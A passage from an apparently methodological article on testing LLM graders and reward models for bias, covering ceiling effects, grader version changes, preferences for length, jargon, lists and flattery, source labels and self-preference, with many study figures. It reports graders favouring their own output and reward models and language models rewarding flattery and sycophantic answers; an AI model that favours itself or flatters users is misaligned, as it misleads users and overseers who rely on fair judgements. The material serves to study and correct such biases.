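|---|---|---|---|---|
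| Report A | 9.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Report B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The label appears to help the weaker report twice as much, although its true effect is the same for both. If famous laboratories had written most of the strong reports, a tester might conclude that the grader gives the label less weight when the laboratory is famous. Testing more reports would make this false conclusion look more certain. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) discusses the general problem, which arises whenever researchers compare changes between groups on a bounded scale.

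When graders already score responses near the top of the scale, a test can miss a bias that would raise scores. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), graders with access to the correct answer gave correct responses an average of 4.90 out of 5. A flattering label could raise that average by at most 0.10 points, while an unflattering label could lower it by up to 3.90, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the graders respond only to bad reputations. Without access to the correct answer, the graders gave correct responses an average of 3.91, which leaves more room for an increase.

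The simplest precaution is to choose items that score near the middle of the scale. If that isn't possible, the tester can check whether the effect persists among items away from the ends. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) made this check on unexplained drops in score. The drops still averaged 0.23 points among items below the ceiling, so closeness to the top couldn't fully explain them.

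A Tobit model can correct for scores capped at 10 by treating a 10 as "10 or more" and estimating the effect on the underlying scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a survey of people's attitudes to policy risks, shows when this matters. In one of its studies, personalised AI scenarios raised the share of answers at the maximum by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than those from ordinary regression. In another, fewer than 1% of answers to a budget question were at the maximum, and the two methods gave nearly the same estimate (0.13 and 0.12). The correction depends on assumptions about how the underlying scores vary, so it can't recover much when nearly every item has the top score.

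Scores at the bottom of the scale cause the same problem, and some graders give them more readily than others. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment by comparing their replies in test and control conversations. One grader gave the control replies an average of 0.29, while a second rarely gave a zero and averaged 1.21. Of 24 planned comparisons, 22 were significant with the first grader and only 12 with the second. For two Claude models, whose control replies had scored lowest, the effects changed sign. The two graders still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order overall, so a tester who compared only the rankings would have missed the problem.

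### New versions of the grader

An audit describes the version of the grader that the tester used, and developers replace versions often. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays on a 0–1,000 scale. In all five comparisons between older and newer models, the average score changed by more than chance would explain.

| Change of grader | Change in average score |
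|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen marks fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human marks, even if the students' writing had stayed the same. Correlation with human marks wouldn't reveal this shift, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves a correlation unchanged. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

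These results don't show that a hidden bias changes between versions, because Sunkavalli measured severity, not paired differences. If a new version scores every essay 133 points lower, the difference within each counterfactual pair stays the same, but the flip rate can change. For example, if the pass mark is 600 and the old version gives the two essays in a pair 610 and 590, one passes and the other fails. The new version gives them 477 and 457, so the difference is still 20 points, but both essays fail and the verdict no longer flips.

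New versions also seem to change which items a grader favours. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, upgrades within a family of models changed 34–52% of the items selected for the top 30%, which was 12–35 percentage points more than changed when the same version repeated the selection. A uniform change in severity would have left the selection unchanged. Vohra and Ravikiran also cite an audit of résumé screening by Gao, Jiang and Yan in which racial bias reversed direction between older and newer models. A preference or a null result found in one version may therefore not carry over to the next.

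A tester can detect changes in severity with little work by scoring a fixed set of items with both versions. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. To find out whether a preference has changed, the tester has to rerun the counterfactual pairs, and usually needs more of them than it takes to detect a preference in one version. The old version may not be available for that comparison. Sonnet 4's provider withdrew access partway through the study, before the model had scored the English essays.

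## Testing for a preference for words and styles

A grader that rewards technical terms, citations, lists, length or flattery can give a weak answer a high score because of how it is written. The test follows the steps already described but is harder, because these features often come with real differences in quality and people respond to them too. It therefore isn't always clear what an unbiased grader would do.

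### Isolating each feature

| Feature | What tends to change with it | A tighter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Technical terms | Precision, added claims | Swap exact synonyms from a fixed list, such as "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" |
| Citations | Evidence, length | Compare a real supporting source with a real but irrelevant one |
| List formatting | Wording, headings, order | Have software put the same sentences into bullet points |
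| Length | Information, errors | Add only restatements, and use questions with known answers |
| Flattery | Agreement with the user's claim | Add praise but keep the answer's verdict on the claim |

Rewriting the whole text is quicker but makes unwanted changes harder to spot, even for models that check the rewrites. *Same Change, Different Meaning* changed a qualifier, for example from "often" to "always", on its own or as part of a broader rewrite. Four checking models wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a rewrite. Giving them a checklist cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points.

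Tests with citations show why a tester should add the feature to each answer in turn. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had a model invent a book reference and attach it to the worse of two answers, expecting a biased grader to favor that answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reused these answers and references but also attached the references to the better answers. They tested seven language models and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

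The decision models marked down answers that had references. A typical model picked the better answer 66% of the time before references were added, 81% when the worse answer had a reference, and 41% when the better answer had one. A test that added references only to worse answers would have made this bias look like an improvement in accuracy.

Marking answers down for their references may not be a bias, because the references were fake and some were implausible. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, an answer that adds 6 and 5 cites page 45 of a book on basic arithmetic. As Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge, only a test with real citations could show whether the graders were wrong to mark those answers down.

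Graders also differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter answers. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five language models from 2026 penalized it. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found that three models preferred expanded answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. As a control, Soumik cut some answers short, and every model preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. The graders could therefore distinguish complete answers from incomplete ones, whichever length they preferred.

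Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems to vary the length of answers while keeping correctness fixed. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the concise correct ones. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. An older model preferred the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

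### Comparing graders with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how graders and people respond to five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The flattery questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions asked about research on language technology.

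GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The two rewrites formed the pair, following the RATE method. Four reward models and three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority choice served as the human verdict.

The study uses two measures:

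- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the version with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the grader's choice differs from the human majority's.

A grader can match people on the first measure and do badly on the second. Suppose a grader and the human majority each choose the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs. Both have a skew of 60%, but they could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 80 pairs, depending on how much their two sets of 60 overlap. If their choices were unrelated, they would disagree on about 48.

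The reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The figure was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, 40.6% for flattery and 12.6% for structure. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people usually chose it too.

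The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, so they didn't favour it overall, but they also didn't share people's clear dislike of it. Given how often the models and people each chose jargon, unrelated choices would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models followed people's judgement on jargon no better than chance.

People chose the flattering version roughly 50% of the time, the reward models slightly less often, and the language models about 75–85% of the time. The language models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

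Part of the measured disagreement comes from noise in the human verdicts. If each person has a 70% chance of choosing the version that most people would prefer, the majority of three people is right 78% of the time, so a perfect grader would still appear miscalibrated on 22% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rates imply that the three people were unanimous on 57% of the vagueness pairs they could settle, but on only 16% of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time. People preferred shorter answers on average, but their verdict on any particular length pair is weak evidence.

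Some pairs also differed in more than the feature being tested. In the published example for length, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a claim about the hormone cortisol, so it contains more information as well as more words. The jargon instruction didn't require the rewriter to leave everything else unchanged. For structure, the appendix has the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing lists should be. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, both versions may have been lists.

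The answers in each vagueness pair differ in quality by design, because the rewriter had to mention many topics without giving enough detail. A grader that prefers the vague answers is failing at its task, regardless of any style preference.

### From the training data to the grader

All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the features in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from it. Annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the comparisons where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of those where only one contained jargon.

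A reward model can turn such a mild imbalance into a much stricter rule. Under the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, a bonus of 0.18 points for jargon reproduces a 54.4% chance of being chosen, since 1/(1 + e^−0.18) is about 0.54. But if two answers are otherwise equal, a grader that picks the higher score will choose the one with jargon every time. Other differences between the answers can hide a bonus this small in ordinary comparisons, but a counterfactual pair removes most of them.

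The imbalance can also arise without anyone liking the feature. Suppose annotators choose the more accurate answer 80% of the time and ignore formatting, and the more accurate answer happens to be the one with a list 60% of the time. They will then choose the answer with the list in

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

of cases. A reward model that can see lists but can't judge accuracy would learn to reward lists, because lists are the best clue it has.

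Bharadwaj and colleagues use correlations to argue that something like this happened. On the test pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. So on average the models leaned towards the features, and people leaned slightly away. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, which compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their opposite signs.

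These correlations are good evidence that the models and people respond differently, because the pairs vary the feature deliberately. They are much weaker evidence that the training data caused the difference, since the study has no reward model trained on data without the imbalance. The three language models were trained differently and showed some of the same preferences, so this collection can't be the only source of them.

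The pattern across features doesn't fit the explanation well either. Structure had the largest reported imbalance, but the reward models chose the list as often as people did. Jargon had a small imbalance, and the models chose jargon less than half the time. For length, the correlation in the training sample was about the same as among the people in the test, who mostly chose the shorter version, so an imbalance in that sample doesn't easily explain the reward models' preference for longer answers. That preference might come from the rest of the collection or from the language models underlying the reward models.

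Planting a preference in the training data gives more direct evidence. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a flattering phrase to part of a preference dataset, making the phrase a strong but unreliable sign of the better answer. A standard reward model trained on this data was generally the least accurate of the three types compared, especially when much of the data contained the phrase. This shows that a reward model can learn such a preference from its data, though the planted signal was stronger than a 54.4% imbalance.

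### Retraining on counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences. They took training comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o write the feature into the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the new comparisons, in which the answer with the feature always loses. They needed between 500 and 1,000 rewritten examples for each feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

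| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Only the drops in disagreement for jargon and vagueness are clearly different from zero. The intervals ignore the pairing, so they are probably too wide.

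The retraining seems to have made the models match people slightly less closely on structure and flattery, because it taught them to avoid both when they already chose lists as often as people did and flattery a little less often. A tester should therefore measure the gap between the grader and people before anyone tries to correct it.

Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test. GPT-4o wrote the feature into both the training examples and the test answers, using similar instructions, so the models could have learned partly to recognise its rewrites. Jargon written by people would make a harder test. The retraining also shows only that new data can remove a preference, not that the old data created it.

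### Starting from disagreements with people

In *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint, Hamin Koo, Chanjoo Jung and colleagues at Yonsei University and Microsoft used disagreements between graders and people to choose which features to test. To measure each feature's strength, they added it to a different set of items, on which the grader and people had agreed, and checked whether the verdict changed.

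EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports the main figures. The researchers began with 1,830 cases from five public datasets in which people unanimously disagreed with the model. These suggested five features of presentation, and the average reversal rates across graders were:

| Feature added | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
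| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts when the researchers recast answers as comprehensive lists, and 36.6% when they changed the length in a separate test. (The first figure matches Bharadwaj and colleagues' average disagreement only by coincidence.)

The narrative rewrites give a rough neutral baseline for these rates. If they changed about as much text as the other rewrites, around 8% of verdicts may flip after any large rewrite. Lists would still have a substantial effect, but the apparent effect of jargon could just be sensitivity to rewriting. The test also starts with items where the grader agreed with people, so every reversal, even a random one, moves the grader away from the human verdict. A "comprehensive" list may well cover more than the original answer, which would justify some reversals.

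The preprint also presents a correction that needs no retraining, which estimates each feature's effect by regression and subtracts it from the grader's judgement. According to EconoTimes, this corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts that the features had caused. He and colleagues instead retrained their reward models, using examples that targeted the preferences their method had found. The retrained models did better on two tests of bias and about as well as before on a general test.

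### When people are a fair standard

People's preferences are a fair standard for judging what readers consider clear or useful, provided the raters resemble those readers. Online workers in the United States and Britain judged Bharadwaj and colleagues' jargon pairs. Their preference for plain language is good evidence about how a grader should treat answers meant for the public. It is weaker evidence about engineering reports, and the rewriter had been instructed to produce text that would suit technical readers.

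Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. They were better at noticing when an impressive overview lacked substance, but they also knew what the study was testing for. Independent specialists would have been a better choice.

People are least reliable as a standard when it comes to flattery. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering and agreeable answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose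 it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

These preferences may conflict with what people say they want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI. A reward model that closely matches people's choices could therefore have low miscalibration and still reward something they would reject on reflection.

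The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the flattering version only about half the time, but they were reading praise addressed to somebody else. People may find flattery more persuasive when it is about them, so this figure could understate the bias in users' ratings of their own conversations.

Agreeing with the user is sometimes correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A flattery test should therefore include both users who are right and users who are wrong, because a grader that rewards agreement only when the user is right is working correctly.

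*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* recommends correcting graders relative to human preferences if the goal is to match people. If the goal is accuracy, questions with known answers are a better standard. Fein and colleagues used such questions to test the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Adding the phrase should lower a good reward model's score for a correct answer and raise its score for a wrong one. All five reward models they tested significantly preferred wrong answers without the phrase.

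## Testing for a preference for a source

Telling a grader who wrote a text can change the score it gives. To test for this, a tester submits the same text with no source named, with its true source and with a false one.

### Crossing the label with the author

If every label is true, the tester can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Suppose a language model grades some of its own essays and some by another model. The tester shows it every essay twice, once under each label, and gets these hypothetical averages.

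| Actual author | Labelled as the grader's own | Labelled as the other model's |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 8 | 7 |
| The other model | 7 | 6 |

The full table shows that the grader adds one point to any essay labelled as its own, whoever wrote it, and that the grader's essays score one point higher whatever the label. The first point has nothing to do with the essay's content. The second could be favouritism, or the grader's essays could be better. With true labels only, the tester would see just the 8 and the 6, and might conclude that the grader favours its own work by two points.

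Suppose a grader gives essays it wrote an 8 when they are labelled as its own and a 7 when they are labelled as another model's. Scoring the same essays without a label shows which label is responsible for the difference. An unlabelled score of 7 would mean that the grader's own label raises the score, and an 8 would mean that the other model's label lowers it.

### Statements attributed to a person from China

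Germani and Spitale (2025) used false labels in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800 statements. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, from 0 to 1, under ten attributions: no source, an unnamed language model, each of the four models by name, "a person", and a person from France, the United States or China. This produced 192,000 ratings.

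When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. This is partly because the models had written what they considered the right position on each topic, and these positions were mostly similar. Taiwan's sovereignty was an exception, as DeepSeek Reasoner's average agreement was 92% with its own statements but 56% with Grok 2's.

In the preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, naming "a person from China" as the author lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.18 percentage points overall, compared with naming no source. On politics and international relations, its agreement fell by 24.43 points, Grok 2's by 14.22, Mistral's by 4.51 (not statistically significant) and o3-mini's by 2.64. The label "a person" had only a small effect, so the drop came mainly from the nationality. Ratings were already near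 the top of the scale, so the study could easily have missed labels that increase agreement.

The University of Zurich's news article about the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, also reports that the models agreed more with statements attributed to people than with those attributed to other AI models. The difference was tiny. Attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by at most 0.85 points, and slightly raised it for o3-mini.

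### Prejudice or an inference about the speaker

In one example, DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when the author was "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation for the zero was that a Chinese person would be expected to follow the One-China principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China. Germani and Spitale argue that the model assumes people share their government's position and judges the statement from that position, rather than showing xenophobia.

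Other results fit this explanation. Grok 2 rated a statement supporting publicly funded universal healthcare at 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", on the grounds that it didn't match the American system. The Chinese label had no visible effect on environmental topics. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements from a Chinese author (+1.17 points) and slightly less with those from an American one (−1.47). General hostility to Chinese authors would not produce these last two results.

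But the inference doesn't justify the score, because whether a Chinese person is likely to support Taiwan's sovereignty has no bearing on whether the argument for it is good. Assuming that individuals share their government's views is also stereotyping, and it does the most harm to people who disagree with their government. If a platform used such a grader to moderate political posts, the grader could rate a Chinese dissident's post lower than an identical post by a foreigner.

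The instructions may have encouraged the inference, because they had the models rate how much they agreed with a statement, not how well it was argued. A model could have taken the author's nationality as a hint about whose viewpoint to adopt. A follow-up could have the models rate the quality of the argument and include statements that match the Chinese government's position. A Chinese label should lower the scores of those statements if the models are prejudiced against Chinese authors, but not if they are checking whether the view fits the author.

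In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored the quality of the writing in four documents from 0 to 10 under different filenames. Claude and Gemini gave scores about 0.05 points lower under "Document_from_Chen" than under "Document_from_Sergey", and GPT gave the same scores under both. This suggests that Chinese names don't carry a large general penalty. It doesn't settle the Taiwan case, because a surname is a weaker cue than a stated nationality and none of the documents was about international politics.

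### Label effects that vary between documents

The average effects in Popov's study were small, but the effects on individual documents were larger. Gemini scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey", but a book extract 0.35 points lower. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude instead of a rival model, but the book extract 0.56 points lower.

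Each grader scored each version 152 times, so random variation between runs can't explain these differences, but sensitivity to wording still could. A neutral edit, such as swapping in a second name that signals the same thing, would have measured that sensitivity. The study's narrow confidence intervals also apply only to these four documents.

A second experiment used 90 texts that the same three model families had written from 30 briefs. All three graders scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under an AI model's name than under a person's. About 63% of the variation caused by labels was consistent across texts for GPT and Gemini, but only 18% was for Claude, so Claude's average is a poor guide to how a label will affect its score for any one text.

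The way the grader receives the label can matter too. In an informal check, naming Claude as the source raised the score Claude gave the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename and text were both in the prompt. When Claude opened the document as an uploaded file, the same label lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. A tester should therefore present the source the same way the system under test does.

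### Authors' reputations

In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) tested whether an author's reputation affects the score of a scientific abstract. They had a language model invent a strong and a weak CV for the first author of each of 500 recent abstracts from five fields. Four models from 2024 or earlier (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored each abstract from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, with and without a CV. For another 1,000 abstracts, the researchers compared scores without an author's name to scores with a famous researcher listed as first author.

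Weak CVs had the most consistent effect, lowering scores in many comparisons. Famous names raised scores less consistently, and strong CVs had the smallest effect. The smallest model was the least affected. The researchers suggest this may be because larger models know more about authors and institutions, but that is a guess based on only four models.

Because many abstracts already had the top score on several criteria, the researchers looked for increases among the tenth with the lowest baseline scores and for decreases among the tenth with the highest. This choice can produce the expected result even if the grader has no bias. Some abstracts are in the lowest tenth partly because the baseline prompt happened to suit them badly, and those tend to score higher after any change to the prompt.

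For example, suppose abstracts differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and each version of the prompt shifts each score at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. When the prompt changes, the lowest-scoring tenth would rise by about 0.16 points, and the highest-scoring tenth would fall by the same amount. The researchers got identical scores when they ran each experiment twice, but that doesn't rule out sensitivity to the prompt. They could have avoided the problem by selecting abstracts with a third version of the prompt. The experiments also had no control with a neutral CV or an unknown author's name.

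The ten criteria could help separate unjustified effects from defensible ones. An author's record might be weak evidence of whether a result is original, but it isn't evidence of whether the abstract being graded contains spelling mistakes.

### Self-preference and hard questions

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from others. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favoured their own news summaries, and that models better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. Later researchers pointed out that a model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so some used only questions with known answers and counted how often a grader chose its own wrong answer over another model's correct one.

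Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this still isn't a fair test. A model that gets a question wrong will probably also have trouble judging other answers to it. A grader that can't tell which answer is right might guess, and would then choose its own wrong answer half the time without favouring itself.

To allow for this, they replaced the grader's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model and asked the grader to compare that with the same correct answer. The measure of self-preference is then

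excess = P(chooses its own wrong answer) − P(chooses another model's wrong answer)

For tasks without a known answer, such as summarising, a panel of other models or a single strong model decided which response was worse. Across 37,448 comparisons, the new baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method measured. About half of the tests still showed statistically significant self-preference beyond that baseline, and the results varied widely.

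| Grader | Task | Chooses its own worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | General-knowledge questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General-knowledge questions | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The last row comes from a repeat of the 2024 summary experiment. GPT-4 chose its own worse summaries less often than it chose other models' worse summaries, which is the opposite of self-preference, but the result is based on only 59 cases.

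The 89.6% figure mainly reflects the older method's wrong baseline. A grader that always guesses would score 50% on the old measure, and the new baseline would remove all of that score. Even so, several of the excesses that remain here are much larger than the average hidden bias that Arcuschin and colleagues reported.

The baseline may also remove some real favouritism if the replacement answer comes from a model the grader favours. Awuni and colleagues cite evidence that graders favour models that work similarly to themselves, and a later section covers graders that favour models trained on their output. The two wrong answers may not be equally bad, since the researchers matched them only on losing to the same correct answer. They found similar results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the grader, or that came from models of similar overall ability.

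### Self-preference without writing style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having models select items rather than write text. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and asked each to choose the 20 most useful for a story. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 selections. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

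The same ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing who had made it. Seven of them gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most of the other graders also rated its selections highly. The researchers therefore used a regression to account for how lenient each grader is and how good each model's selections are. With those adjustments, the average self-preference was 0.18 points.

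Two graders, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave one of two neighbouring scores in at least 81% of their ratings on each quality. Without them, the estimate fell to 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). There is good reason to exclude such graders, because a grader that scores nearly everything alike will overrate its own selections if the other graders score them low, and this looks like self-preference.

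An alternative analysis kept all ten graders and let each have its own degree of self-preference. The average self-preference was again not significantly different from zero, but the graders varied widely around it, with standard deviations of 0.41 to 0.63 points. Some may favour their own selections while others score theirs lower. The blind test is evidence against a general tendency, but not against self-preference in any particular grader.

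In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs of selections for each grader. Each pair contained one of the grader's own selections and one of another model's, which the grader had scored almost equally when blind. The grader then scored each selection twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model".

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the grader's own | Labelled as another model's |
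|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labelling a selection as the grader's own raised its score by about 0.43 points, whether or not the label was true. All ten graders gave higher scores under this label. Compared with their blind scores, six graders gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

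The table can't show whether graders favour selections they actually made, because the researchers chose pairs with nearly equal blind scores. Only the first experiment provides evidence on that.

Choosing story ingredients is also an unusual task with no right answer, and nobody checked the scoring criteria against human judgement. The researchers therefore repeated the label test on research proposals, after having another model even out their style. The grader's own label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so the label doesn't simply make graders more generous.

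### Why the studies disagree

Other recent studies find clear self-preference in blind tests. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight unlabelled answers. For each answer, they calculated

average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote it

Every model ranks the same answers, so a model gets no credit for writing good ones. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). This slightly overstates how far each model moves its own answer up, because an answer also loses places when the other models move theirs up. After correcting for this, the average was about 1.07 places.

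Difficulty judging the answers can't explain the whole result. A model that ranked at random would, on average, place its own answer in the middle, which is too high for a weak answer and too low for a strong one. But the models with the strongest answers also favoured themselves.

In the second experiment, Popov predicted each score from the grader's general leniency and the writer's general strength, then checked whether graders scored texts from their own model family higher than predicted. GPT scored its family's texts 0.34 points above the prediction and Gemini 0.55 points above, while Claude scored its family's texts 0.28 points below.

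In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) told each of 40 model versions that an answer was either its own or another model's. The models rated an answer's reliability 0.105 points higher, out of 7, when it was labelled as their own. The study also tested whether this label made models less willing to correct wrong answers, but the 34 versions in that comparison corrected every one under both labels, so the test couldn't have shown a difference.

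| Study | Blind preference for own work | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 0.00 out of 7, after excluding two graders | +0.43 for "own" over "other" |
| Ansari and colleagues | +1.22 places out of 8 | −0.09 places when models saw every author's name |
| Popov | +0.34, +0.55 and −0.28 out of 10 | +0.02 to +0.16 for own name over rivals', on own texts |
| Satla and Nagaraj | not tested | +0.105 out of 7 for "own" over "other" |

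The blind results probably differ partly because the medical answers and Popov's texts included the models' own writing, while the story selections didn't. Graders may favour a familiar style, and may also apply the standards they used when writing. A model that favours thoroughness will write thorough answers and then rank thorough answers highly, even without recognising its own. Ansari and colleagues compared models with one another and not with doctors, so their results can't show whether a model was wrong to rank its own answer highly.

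The label effects probably differ because "your own selection" directly identifies the work as the grader's own, whereas a model's name does so only if the grader can recognize that name as its own. Labels can also have a larger effect when the task is subjective.

### What removing source labels fixes

If the grader never sees a source, false and irrelevant labels can't affect the score. Removing labels would prevent both the drop for statements attributed to "a person from China" and the 0.43-point bonus for "your own selection". The removal has to cover every item, including its filename and other metadata as well as the visible byline. In Popov's first experiment, documents with a person's name in the filename scored higher than unlabelled ones, so removing the names from only some documents would put those documents at a disadvantage.

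Hiding the authors' names does not remove a grader's preference for its own writing. In the medical study, showing the names reduced this preference by 0.09 places, so hiding them would not have helped. Hiding names also leaves clues in the text, such as a writer's characteristic phrases. Popov notes that EU law now requires AI developers to mark generated text in machine-readable form, which could give a grader another clue.

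Ansari and colleagues recommend using a panel of judges from different model families, which reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If eight judges rank the answers and one of them wrote an answer, including that judge's ranking improves the answer's average rank by 1.22/8, or about 0.15 places. An answer from a model outside the panel doesn't get this advantage. Leaving out each judge's ranking of its own answer removes the advantage.

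Sometimes the source is relevant, for example when a grader has to decide how far to trust a measurement it can't check. In that case, the grader can score the text without the source, then reconsider the score with the source, so that readers can see how much the source changed the result. The University of Zurich article similarly suggests asking the same question with and without the source. For a single text, though, a small difference between the two scores may be due to chance.

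## Testing for a preference for a supplier or brand

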